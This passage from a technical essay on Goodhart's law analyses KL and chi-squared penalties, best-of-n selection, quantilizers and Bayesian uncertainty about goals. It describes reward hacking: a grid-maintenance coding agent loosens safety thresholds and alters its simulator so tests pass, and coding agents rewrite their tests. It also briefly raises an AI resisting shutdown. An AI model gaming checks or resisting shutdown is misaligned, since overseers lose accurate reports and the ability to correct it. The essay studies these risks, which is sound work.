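A KL penalty discourages a rare output but sets no hard limit on its probability, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. How large the reward must be depends on β, and the output's probability can change steeply with β. Suppose the one-in-a-billion output has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. At the exact optimum, its probability is 0.002% with β = 0.1, 33% with β = 0.05 and 99% with β = 0.04. A designer who lowered β from 0.1 to 0.04 to get better answers could go from almost never seeing the output to seeing it almost every time. In practice, training may never discover the output, but that would be because it is so rare, not because of the penalty.

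Developers also usually average the penalty over many prompts, so a model can leave its behavior unchanged on 99% of them and diverge on the remaining 1% by a hundred times the average.

### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

The problem is worse when the reward is unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policy can reach any expected reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

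Their construction is simple. Choose a very high reward t, and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is the gain you want. Outputs above t are worth at least t each, so together they add at least c to the expected reward. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls toward zero as t rises.

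For example, suppose the error has the heavy tail from an earlier section, exceeding any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. One output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Raising the probability of such outputs to 1% takes the same 0.15 nats of KL divergence as before, and it adds about 15 to the expected proxy reward, because errors above 1,000 average 1,500. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to only 0.01% gives the same gain and takes about 0.0024 nats.

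None of this improves the answers much if the true value is light-tailed, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model can't then have a much higher true value. The policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces something that the reward model enormously overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, but they prove only an absence of benefit. The rare outputs could be harmless gibberish or seriously harmful, and the KL penalty puts no useful limit on what they are.

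If the reward is light-tailed, occasionally producing extreme outputs raises the average reward very little. Under a bell curve, the top one-in-a-billion outputs score only about six standard deviations above the mean, so producing them 1% of the time adds about 0.06 standard deviations. Exponential reweighting adds 0.55 for the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no ceiling, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

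The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL would more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target, as some developers do by adjusting β during training. To make its exploits more extreme while staying near that target, a model must either exploit less often or let its ordinary answers slip back toward the quality of the base model. Once exploits supply most of the reward, letting quality slip loses less reward than exploiting less often. This argument is informal, and they didn't test it by training a model.

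A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the reward's range, but this can create a different error. If a trading system's reward stops changing beyond some level of profit or loss, it can penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for the Llama texts, which are much closer to real use, showed no sign of a heavy tail.

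Because random sampling reveals little about extreme outputs, they also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would overrate. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, far too little to justify the divergence.

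This is good evidence that these two models were not open to the zero-KL exploit, although a stronger search might find worse strings. The experiments measured the tail of the reward, while the theorem concerns the tail of the error, but a thin-tailed reward usually means a thin-tailed error. The results are weaker evidence about other reward models. Rewards that come from profit, clicks or other quantities in the world could easily have heavier tails than a neural network's ratings.

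Light-tailed errors don't make a reward safe to optimize either. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true scores fell under strong optimization, which can't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse, so the errors aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

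### A penalty that notices rare actions

The obvious repair is a penalty that grows faster when an action becomes much likelier. Chi-squared divergence does this by averaging the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,B) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{B(x)}\right] - 1$$

For the action that went from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence was 0.15 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

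It is still weaker than a cap. A 0.01-quantilizer has a probability cap of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-billion action could become with each of these three numbers as the limit.

| Limit | Highest possible probability of the action |
|---|---|
| Probability cap of 100 | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 0.03% |
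| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 25% |

*Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from the chi-squared measure. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the base policy, and measure each in its own standard deviations. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Optimization can shift the average of that remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

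$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

For example, if a policy gains 2 standard deviations on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 9, and r is 0.9, its true gain is at least 0.77 standard deviations. If r is 0.6, the lower bound is −0.67, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from. Unlike the theorems above, this result needs no assumption about tails or independence. But a designer has to estimate r, which requires some way of measuring the true reward.

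The paper also applies the penalty to the situations a policy reaches, not only to the actions it chooses in them. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time takes almost the same actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions.

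The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
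| Glucose control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing situations, and little from switching to chi-squared. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs, so its steadier results are a stronger argument for it there than its higher score.

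These results probably overstate somewhat how well all the penalties work, because the researchers picked the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot directly on it for comparison because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

### Selecting answers more cautiously

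Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty without training the model at all. The solution to their version of the problem multiplies each output's base probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{g(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, so this penalty does produce a quantilizer's kind of cap. With β = 0.05 the cap is 21, and the one-in-a-billion output that reached 33% under the KL penalty stays at about one in 48 million.

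The difference is smaller but still clear in Gans's three-output example, where the proxy slightly overrates the rare bad answer C. With β = 0.01, the KL solution returns C 23% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.78, while the chi-squared solution returns C 8% of the time and has an expected true value of 0.86. The same β doesn't mean the same pressure under the two penalties, so this comparison is only an illustration. Both solutions end up always answering C if β is small enough.

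To sample from this solution, Huang and colleagues draw N answers and use their scores to estimate λ. They then go through the answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. Drawing more answers improves the approximation without making the system select harder, because β alone sets the selection pressure. Sampling from the KL solution this way could take e^(1/β) draws, or about 485 million for β = 0.05, while the chi-squared version needs a few dozen or a few hundred.

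They compared the method with best-of-n on three sets of test questions, using four reward models. The results below are for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on grade-school math problems with up to 8,192 draws. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61 | +0.87 |
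| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.12 | +12.44 |

Pessimistic sampling helped most with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. It made no clear difference with the two strongest. Across the three sets of questions, it had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors pessimistic sampling, since Huang and colleagues tuned β but left best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Tuning n as well would probably have led to far fewer draws. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as any other method on questions whose answers are simply right or wrong.

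Khalaf and colleagues concentrate on that tuning. In each of the four outcomes that their analysis allows, listed in an earlier section, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, so if there is a peak, a simple search can find it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates the average true reward r(u) at each percentile u, and solves

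$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In best-of-n, drawing more answers can stop helping after a certain point. For example, suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile, as a fraction, up to 0.95 and is zero above that. The expected true value of best-of-n is then n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1), which peaks at 0.62 with four draws and falls to 0.07 with fifty.

They also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. Like ordinary best-of-n, it can only return an answer it has drawn, so it keeps the cap of n. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the ranking of the top 5%. From around fifty draws onward, the tuned soft version had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In tests with trained reward models, tuning avoided the decline wherever there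 was one. In some runs, the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best setting was not to select at all.

Anyone who can measure the true reward on a sample can use HedgeTune to find when to stop optimizing. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model or a more expensive reward model as the judge. That judge is still a proxy, though a better one, so any errors it shares with the original proxy would go unnoticed.

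The newest of these methods, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), is meant to work without true scores. It adjusts the penalty for each prompt between KL and chi-squared, depending on how many answers score near the maximum. If only one answer in 10,000 comes within a tenth of the top score, the penalty is closer to KL, because finding a rare good answer takes aggressive selection. If more than half the answers come that close, the penalty is closer to chi-squared. Across three sets of questions and several models, with up to 1,024 draws, the method generally avoided the decline seen with best-of-n and reached higher accuracy than pessimistic sampling.

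Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for the crowded case, where scores have a ceiling and many are near it. Kwa and colleagues mean almost the opposite by the term. Scores can crowd near the top because an arithmetic problem is easy or because the reward model is badly fooled, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. The method therefore depends on crowding and error occurring together in the tasks it is used for, which seems to have been roughly true in these tests but may not be elsewhere. The estimate of crowding is also noisy with fewer than about fifty draws.

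### What developers do when they train reasoning models

A KL penalty is still the usual choice for training on human preferences. *Correlated Proxies* calls it the industry standard, and Hsu and colleagues still describe it as a common default in 2026. Best-of-n is also common. Huang and colleagues say developers use it both to choose answers and throughout the later stages of training frontier models.

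Reasoning models are different because much of their reward comes from programs that check a final answer or run tests. Several developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty when training these models. DeepSeek kept a small penalty when training R1, released in January 2025. ByteDance left it out of DAPO, an open training method published two months later, because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Mistral made the same argument about its Magistral models in June 2025, and added that the penalty didn't justify the compute needed to run a second copy of the model. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the best strength for the penalty varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

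The 2025 paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that there is less need for a KL penalty to keep a model close to its base when a fixed rule checks the answers. A learned reward model becomes unreliable when outputs stop resembling its training data, but a fixed rule doesn't. This argument is convincing for a math problem with one correct number, but less so for a coding agent that can pass its tests by rewriting them. Training without a penalty lets the agent move further from the base model, which gives it more freedom to find such exploits.

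Even without the KL penalty, common training algorithms limit how much the model changes in each update. But they don't limit the total change, so the amount allowed can multiply over a training run, as the cap on best-of-n does over many selections.

Outsiders mostly don't know how much optimization pressure the leading closed models have been under, because the companies that train them generally don't publish their training objectives, penalty strengths or the final KL divergence from the starting model. Publishing the penalty strength β alone wouldn't be enough, since the divergence it allows also depends on how widely the rewards vary. When rewards follow a bell curve, doubling their standard deviation at the same β quadruples the KL divergence at the optimum.

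## How hard should an AI optimize when its goal may be wrong?

Most of the failures so far come from systems that take the proxy score at face value. A system that knew how its proxy tends to go wrong could correct for it. It would estimate the true value V of each option a from its score u(a), and choose the option with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,V(a) \mid U(a) = u(a)\,]$$

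If the system's beliefs about values and errors are correct, no other rule does better on average with the same information. This is the strongest theoretical objection to mild optimization. It makes a quantilizer look like a workaround for a poor model of the goal, and implies that designers should improve that model instead.

Such a system discounts each score according to how unreliable it is likely to be. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar plan scores 2, and the proxy's error on such plans has a standard deviation of 0.5. A strange plan scores 8, but the proxy's error on plans like it has a standard deviation of 3. The formula for regressional Goodhart gives an expected value of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the familiar plan and 8 × 1/10 = 0.8 for the strange one, so the system picks the familiar plan.

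A very high score can be a bad sign. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in 999 ratings out of 1,000 and 10 in the remaining one, and the system can't tell which rating is the bad one. A plan that scores 3 then has an expected value of 2.4, and a plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 3.0. But the expected value falls to 1.3 at a score of 5 and to 0.09 at a score of 6, where the score almost always comes from a bad rating. A maximizer with correct beliefs would therefore choose the plan that scores 4 over the plan that scores 6, and so act like a mild optimizer even though no rule requires it to.

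It also avoids predictable disappointment. Its corrected estimate already accounts for how much top-scoring plans tend to be overrated, so the plan it chooses is, on average, as good as estimated.

### Where the beliefs would have to be right

A system's beliefs are calibrated if they are right on average at every level, so that plans it rates 3 are worth 3 on average. Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that calibration deals with much of regressional Goodhart but not with the extremal kind. A system can learn from experience that a familiar sort of estimate runs too high, but hard search leads it to extreme scores that it has rarely or never seen.

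In the example with one bad rating in 1,000, a system that checks 100 of its ratings has a 90% chance of finding no bad ones. It could reasonably conclude that all its errors are small. It would then expect the plan that scores 6 to be worth 4.8, when the correct figure is 0.09.

Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, doesn't remove this problem, because its strongest guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. An AI is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it can't represent that world exactly. The true objective may also be missing from its hypotheses, and Demski doubts that human preferences amount to an exact utility function that anyone could include. Without a true hypothesis, the AI's beliefs might keep changing however much evidence it gets.

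Hard optimization can sacrifice the true objective even when it is among those the system considers. Suppose the system gives the true objective a probability of 40% and two wrong ones 30% each, and each objective scores plans from 0 to 1. A plan that is perfect by both wrong objectives and worthless by the true one has an expected score of 0.6, so the system prefers it to a plan that is perfect by the true objective alone, which has an expected score of 0.4. In the worst case, the true objective needs a probability above one half to be sure of any influence. Demski expects real cases to be less extreme, because plausible candidate objectives fit the same evidence and will often agree.

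Stuart Armstrong, whose claim that Bayesian uncertainty could defeat Goodhart's law prompted the essay, replied that the worst case depends on what the candidate objectives look like. Suppose two objectives are equally likely, and the value of each equals its share of the resources. An even split then has an expected value of 0.5, and so does giving everything to one objective, so the system will abandon one if the other is even slightly easier to achieve. If the value of each is instead the square root of its share, an even split has an expected value of 0.71, and the system compromises. Designers who believe that losing any important part of what people value would be very bad could give the system that information. Armstrong and Demski agreed that this would help, but not on whether it could solve the problem completely.

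The system's beliefs about its proxy are also a kind of proxy, so if it maximizes expected value under them, it will favor plans whose errors it underestimates. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs might be doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs can be wrong in the same way.

Still, rough beliefs about errors are much better than none. Suppose the system in the example thinks bad ratings are one-tenth as common as they are. It values the plan that scores 6 at about 0.33 and correctly rejects it. But it values a plan that scores 5 at 3.3 and one that scores 4 at 3.2, so it prefers the 5 and loses about 1.7 points of expected true value. Uncertainty about the goal therefore reduces the need for mildness but doesn't remove it.

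### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built this kind of uncertainty into a planning method. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as an observation about what the designer wants, which makes sense only in the context of the situations the designer had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts the main assumption, designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to truly good behavior in the training environment. If M is that environment, Bayes' rule gives

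$$P(\text{true reward} \mid \text{proxy}, M) \;\propto\; P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}, M)\; P(\text{true reward})$$

For example, suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on maps of roads and grass, and leaves the reward for swamp at 0 because no map contains any. The robot would have behaved the same way in training no matter what swamp was worth. The proxy reward is therefore no evidence of swamp's true value, and the robot stays as uncertain about that value as before.

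But uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If crossing a swamp is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and also saves time worth 1, its expected value is 1, so a maximizer would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious by adding a planner that avoids risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares two such planners, one that assumes the worst of 100 reward functions sampled from the system's beliefs and one that subtracts 100 times the variance. Both would almost certainly keep this robot out of the swamp, since the worst case is −9 and the variance is about 67.

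If the robot's beliefs were correct, this caution would lose it 1 point on average. Risk aversion therefore needs another justification, such as distrust of the beliefs or a wish to avoid losses too large to recover from. Better beliefs could also reduce the need for risk aversion. Designers probably forget to mention dangers more often than treats. If +10 were half as likely as each of the other two values, crossing would have an expected value of −1, and even a maximizer would go around.

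A system can also ask its designer about situations where it is very uncertain, as *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Both asking and planning cautiously depend on the robot noticing that something is new, so a robot that can't distinguish swamp from grass will cross the swamp without doing either.

### Setting q from test results

Beliefs that are only roughly right seem to justify only a limited amount of optimization. Demski likes quantilizers partly because they can safely optimize harder when the goal is more certain. But somebody has to choose q, which trades safety against capability, and relying on people to keep it at a safe value is a bad arrangement. A better theory would identify the value that gets people the most of what they want, and the best outcome would be a design where safety and capability improve together.

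One proposal works toward such a theory by deriving q from tests of the proxy. In the simplest version, designers establish that the average gap between proxy score and true value, in either direction, is at most ε over the base distribution. If we count the gap as a hidden cost, the earlier guarantee applies, and a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus ε/q. In the example of 1,000 plans with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the top fraction q scores 10 − 5q on average. The guarantee is therefore

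$$10 - 5q - \frac{\epsilon}{q}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad q = \sqrt{\epsilon/5}$$

With ε = 0.1, the best q is 14% and the guaranteed value is 8.6. With ε = 0.001, the best q is 1.4% and the guaranteed value is 9.86. So if the proxy is a hundred times more accurate, the system should be ten times as selective. If ε is 5 or more, the system shouldn't select at all.

The full proposal replaces the single score with a probability distribution over each policy's true value. Designers measure how much probability this distribution gives to the correct values on test data, then calculate how much worse that could get under a probability cap of 1/q. The system chooses the mix of policies that does best under the worst objective consistent with that result. This mix is often the one a quantilizer would choose, but sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates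 are too uncertain, which an ordinary quantilizer has no reason to do.

The tests have to use plans from the base distribution and measure their true value correctly, and the system has to face similar situations after release. The number of tests needed also grows quickly as the system becomes more selective. Suppose true values run from 0 to 10, like the scores, so that no plan's score can be off by more than 10 points. If designers test 300 plans and find that all were scored correctly, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of plans are scored wrongly. This puts ε at 0.1 or less and justifies a q of 14%. Reaching 1.4% would take 30,000 tests without an error, so being ten times as selective takes about a hundred times as much testing. If the possible harm has no limit, no amount of testing is enough.

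Another objection is that almost any method of restraining a system is optimal for some imagined worst case, so the proof matters only if this worst case is the right one to plan for. The proposal's defender answers that designers can measure the bound on this worst case instead of guessing it. Another critic expects developers to be tempted to optimize a little more than the bound allows, since each small step seems to add little risk. A calculated q may be easier to defend than an arbitrary one, but developers can still ignore it.

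The method also keeps the system's beliefs about the goal fixed after release. The system therefore can't make itself more certain by manipulating the people who give it feedback, but it also can't learn from them. For long tasks, the system would need to know how each action affects the probability of the whole plan. If it only approximates this, the compounding described earlier can return.

### How much information does a safe goal need?

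Instead of limiting optimization, a designer could describe the goal in enough detail that a system can maximize it safely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on how much information this would take. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy for the goal in advance, and the proxy scores outcomes regardless of how they come about. A highly capable agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

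They define a catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about its goal or its surroundings, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The best expected true value such an agent can get is V₀. The second agent understands its surroundings perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary goal. It rearranges the world into something almost certainly worthless to people, so its expected true value V̄ is close to zero, with a small standard deviation σ̄. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

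Their Theorem 1 says that the agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy r̂ contains enough information about the true objective r\*:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

The left side is the mutual information, a lower limit on the length in bits of any fixed-length message from which someone could construct the proxy. The KL divergence on the right compares two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million and V† is one half, the divergence is about 9 bits.

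The other factor, 1/p, is needed because the designer writes the goal before anyone knows what the environment will allow. An agent that knows its environment and tries to bring about one particular outcome has some chance of success, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest such average for any single outcome. If p is one in 1,000, a single safe outcome is of little use, and the goal has to identify roughly 1,000 of them as a contingency plan.

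In the simplest case, the proof divides all outcomes into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The agent takes the top-scoring outcome in that group, so the proxy must favor a safe outcome in every group. Because the values in different groups are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, and the total information required is the sum of the bits needed for each group. With 1,000 groups and 9 bits for each, the proxy needs at least 9,000 bits.

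Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy goal is to have few outages and pass simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Forbidding this trick would not be enough, because there are too many others to list in advance.

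An outcome in this example is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues say that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which makes the total too large to be practical.

This estimate may be far too high even if their theorem applies. Describing a particular outcome can take terabytes, but the theorem requires only enough bits to pick out any safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, however long its description is. With the 9 bits from above and a p of one in a billion, the bound is about 1.1 gigabytes, which is manageable. The number of bits needed per outcome reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They could be that rare, since most possible records of a power grid are gibberish, but the illustration doesn't show how rare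 they are.

The more serious weakness is that Theorem 1 treats the values of different outcomes as independent. Under this assumption, telling the agent that a blackout on Monday is bad gives it no information about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 puts outcomes with the same value into groups and assumes independence only between groups. The factor 1/p then depends on how easily an agent can reach a group. In nearly every environment, an agent can probably reach a broad group, such as all outcomes where the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt. That would put p near 1 and reduce the bound to a few bits.

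In the coding example they avoid this by assuming that all outcomes in a group are achievable in the same environments, so that a group is no easier to reach than any one member. This seems reasonable for outcomes that differ in small details, but not for broad groups. The independence assumption is most plausible far from the training data, where a learned reward's scores may be only weakly related to true value. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about extremal Goodhart for fixed goals that don't generalize well, and it doesn't show that every goal people could write down or train will fail.

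### Why a little pressure can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can still be useful at low optimization pressure (Theorem 3, or Goldilocks' Law). The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then applies exponential reweighting with pressure λ. However few bits the designer may communicate, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give an expected true value higher than V₀, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

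For the proof, they construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise. A small enough η keeps the information below any limit. As λ rises from zero, the expected true value initially rises at the rate

$$\eta \times \mathbb{E}[\,\text{variance of true value among the starting policies}\,]$$

This applies the low-pressure covariance rule from the experiments section to this proxy. The rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

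The gain from optimization pressure can be tiny. Suppose there are two starting policies, worth 1 and 0, with η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1. Even a maximizer would pick the better one only 50.3% of the time. Theorem 3 proves that a little pressure beats none, but it doesn't by itself prove that there is a peak, because more pressure never hurts in this example. The danger of too much pressure comes from Theorem 1.

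The proof also depends on a proxy chosen to be right on average. Wahi's example with the overrated common output shows that some proxies do harm from the first bit of selection. The theorem doesn't show how to find a good proxy or a good λ. Marklund and colleagues suggest staying close to a base policy or stopping early, but they consider reducing the risk without losing capability an open problem. One possible solution is to keep updating the proxy from human feedback while the system works, but their theorems don't cover this.

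### Stopping when things get worse

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, looks at when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off than they started. In his example, the world contains amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, its true value is x + y, and limited resources require that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing it always leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This outcome is worse than a starting world with 3 units of each, but slightly better than one with 2 units of each.

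From this, Neth derives a general condition for when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off. Because resources are limited, maximizing the proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. People end up worse off if one of those omitted things is above its lowest level today and every achievable world where it falls to that level is worse than the present one. This condition plausibly holds for most simple proxies, since few people would give up all beauty, or all health, for more of something else. The result covers only where the optimization ends, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

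His remedy, "chill optimization", is to optimize the best available proxy, stop as soon as things get worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. Someone has to notice whether the true objective is rising or falling, but nobody has to measure it. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the system could first use the spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty. That brings the total to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Raising happiness further would reduce beauty by more than the gain in happiness, so the system stops there.

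Neth doesn't guarantee that this improves on the starting point, because the true value might fall immediately. He also notes that an AI might resist being switched off. People also have to notice the harm while they can still reverse it, which would be hard with the energy grid because the looser thresholds would make the outage count look better until the blackout.

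## Can a mild optimizer do enough to be worth building?

A quantilizer can only choose plans that its base distribution already produces. If that distribution comes from ordinary people, the system is very unlikely to take over the world. But as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are rare in the base distribution, and stricter selection can make both more likely.

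### When only one plan in a billion works

Suppose one plan in a billion solves a problem, and the proxy ranks these plans above all the failures. One plan in a trillion is disastrous and scores higher still. The quantilizer's chances are then:

| q | Chance of solving the problem | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
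| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0% | 100% |

To solve the problem reliably, q has to be close to one in a billion, and the disaster then happens once in 1,000 attempts. A milder setting doesn't help if people keep trying until they get a solution. With q at one in a million, they need about 1,000 attempts, and the total chance of a disaster is again about one in 1,000. Selection multiplies both chances by the same factor, so the risk per solution depends only on how common the two kinds of plan were before selection.

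Lowering q below one in a billion only replaces solutions with disasters. The chance of disaster climbs from 0.1% to 100% as q shrinks by another factor of 1,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* describes a more careful procedure of choosing an acceptable risk first and calculating q from it. If people will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster here, q can't go below one in a million, and the quantilizer fails 999 times in 1,000.

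A better base distribution can change this result, provided that it makes solutions more common relative to disasters.

| Base distribution | Solutions | Disasters | q needed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planners | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Better tools that help only with solutions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
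| More capable planners, who find more of both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Replacing ordinary planners with brilliant ones may therefore save a lot of searching without making the result any safer.

Dividing the problem into steps can also help, as in the earlier 20-step project. If a solution takes three steps and people get each one right once in 1,000 tries, designers can set q at one in 1,000 for each step, provided that somebody can judge the steps separately. If a disaster comes from a single step and has a one-in-a-trillion chance there, its chance rises to at most one in a billion. But a disaster that depends on the combination of steps can become a billion times more likely, because the thousandfold limits for each step multiply. Judging the steps separately also requires already knowing a good deal about the solution, since somebody has to recognize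 the right first step toward an unsolved problem.

Searching is also expensive. A quantilizer that works by drawing samples needs about 1/q drafts to find one in the top fraction q. At a cent per draft, a q of one in a billion costs about $10 million per answer. That provides only 30 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that this method probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, so that developers pay for the search only once, but a faithful copy would produce disasters as often as the quantilizer did.

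### Is a quantilizer just an AI with limited output?

One argument against quantilizers is that they amount to an older safety proposal, limiting how much information an AI can output. According to this argument, a quantilizer scores about as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer that can send only

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}$$

give or take a fixed number of bits. For q = 0.1 this is 3.3 bits, and for q at one in a billion it is 30 bits, slightly more than the information in six random letters.

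The proof has two directions. The first shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer. Suppose the base distribution produces strategies by tossing a coin for each bit of a computer program and then running the program. Suppose also that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one (a "prefix-free" code). The tosses then produce any given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The limited optimizer sends the best program of at most n bits, which has a base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore picks that program or one that scores at least as well.

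For the other direction, suppose a short program generates a fixed list of strategies that look like random draws from the base distribution, so the optimizer only has to send a position on the list. If q is 1 in 1,024, there is about a 99.97% chance that at least one of the first 8,192 strategies is in the top 1 in 1,024. Sending a position among them takes 13 bits instead of 10, and the program adds a number of bits that doesn't depend on q. The optimizer picks the best of these strategies, which is best-of-n with n = 8,192, so it does at least as well as a random pick from the top fraction.

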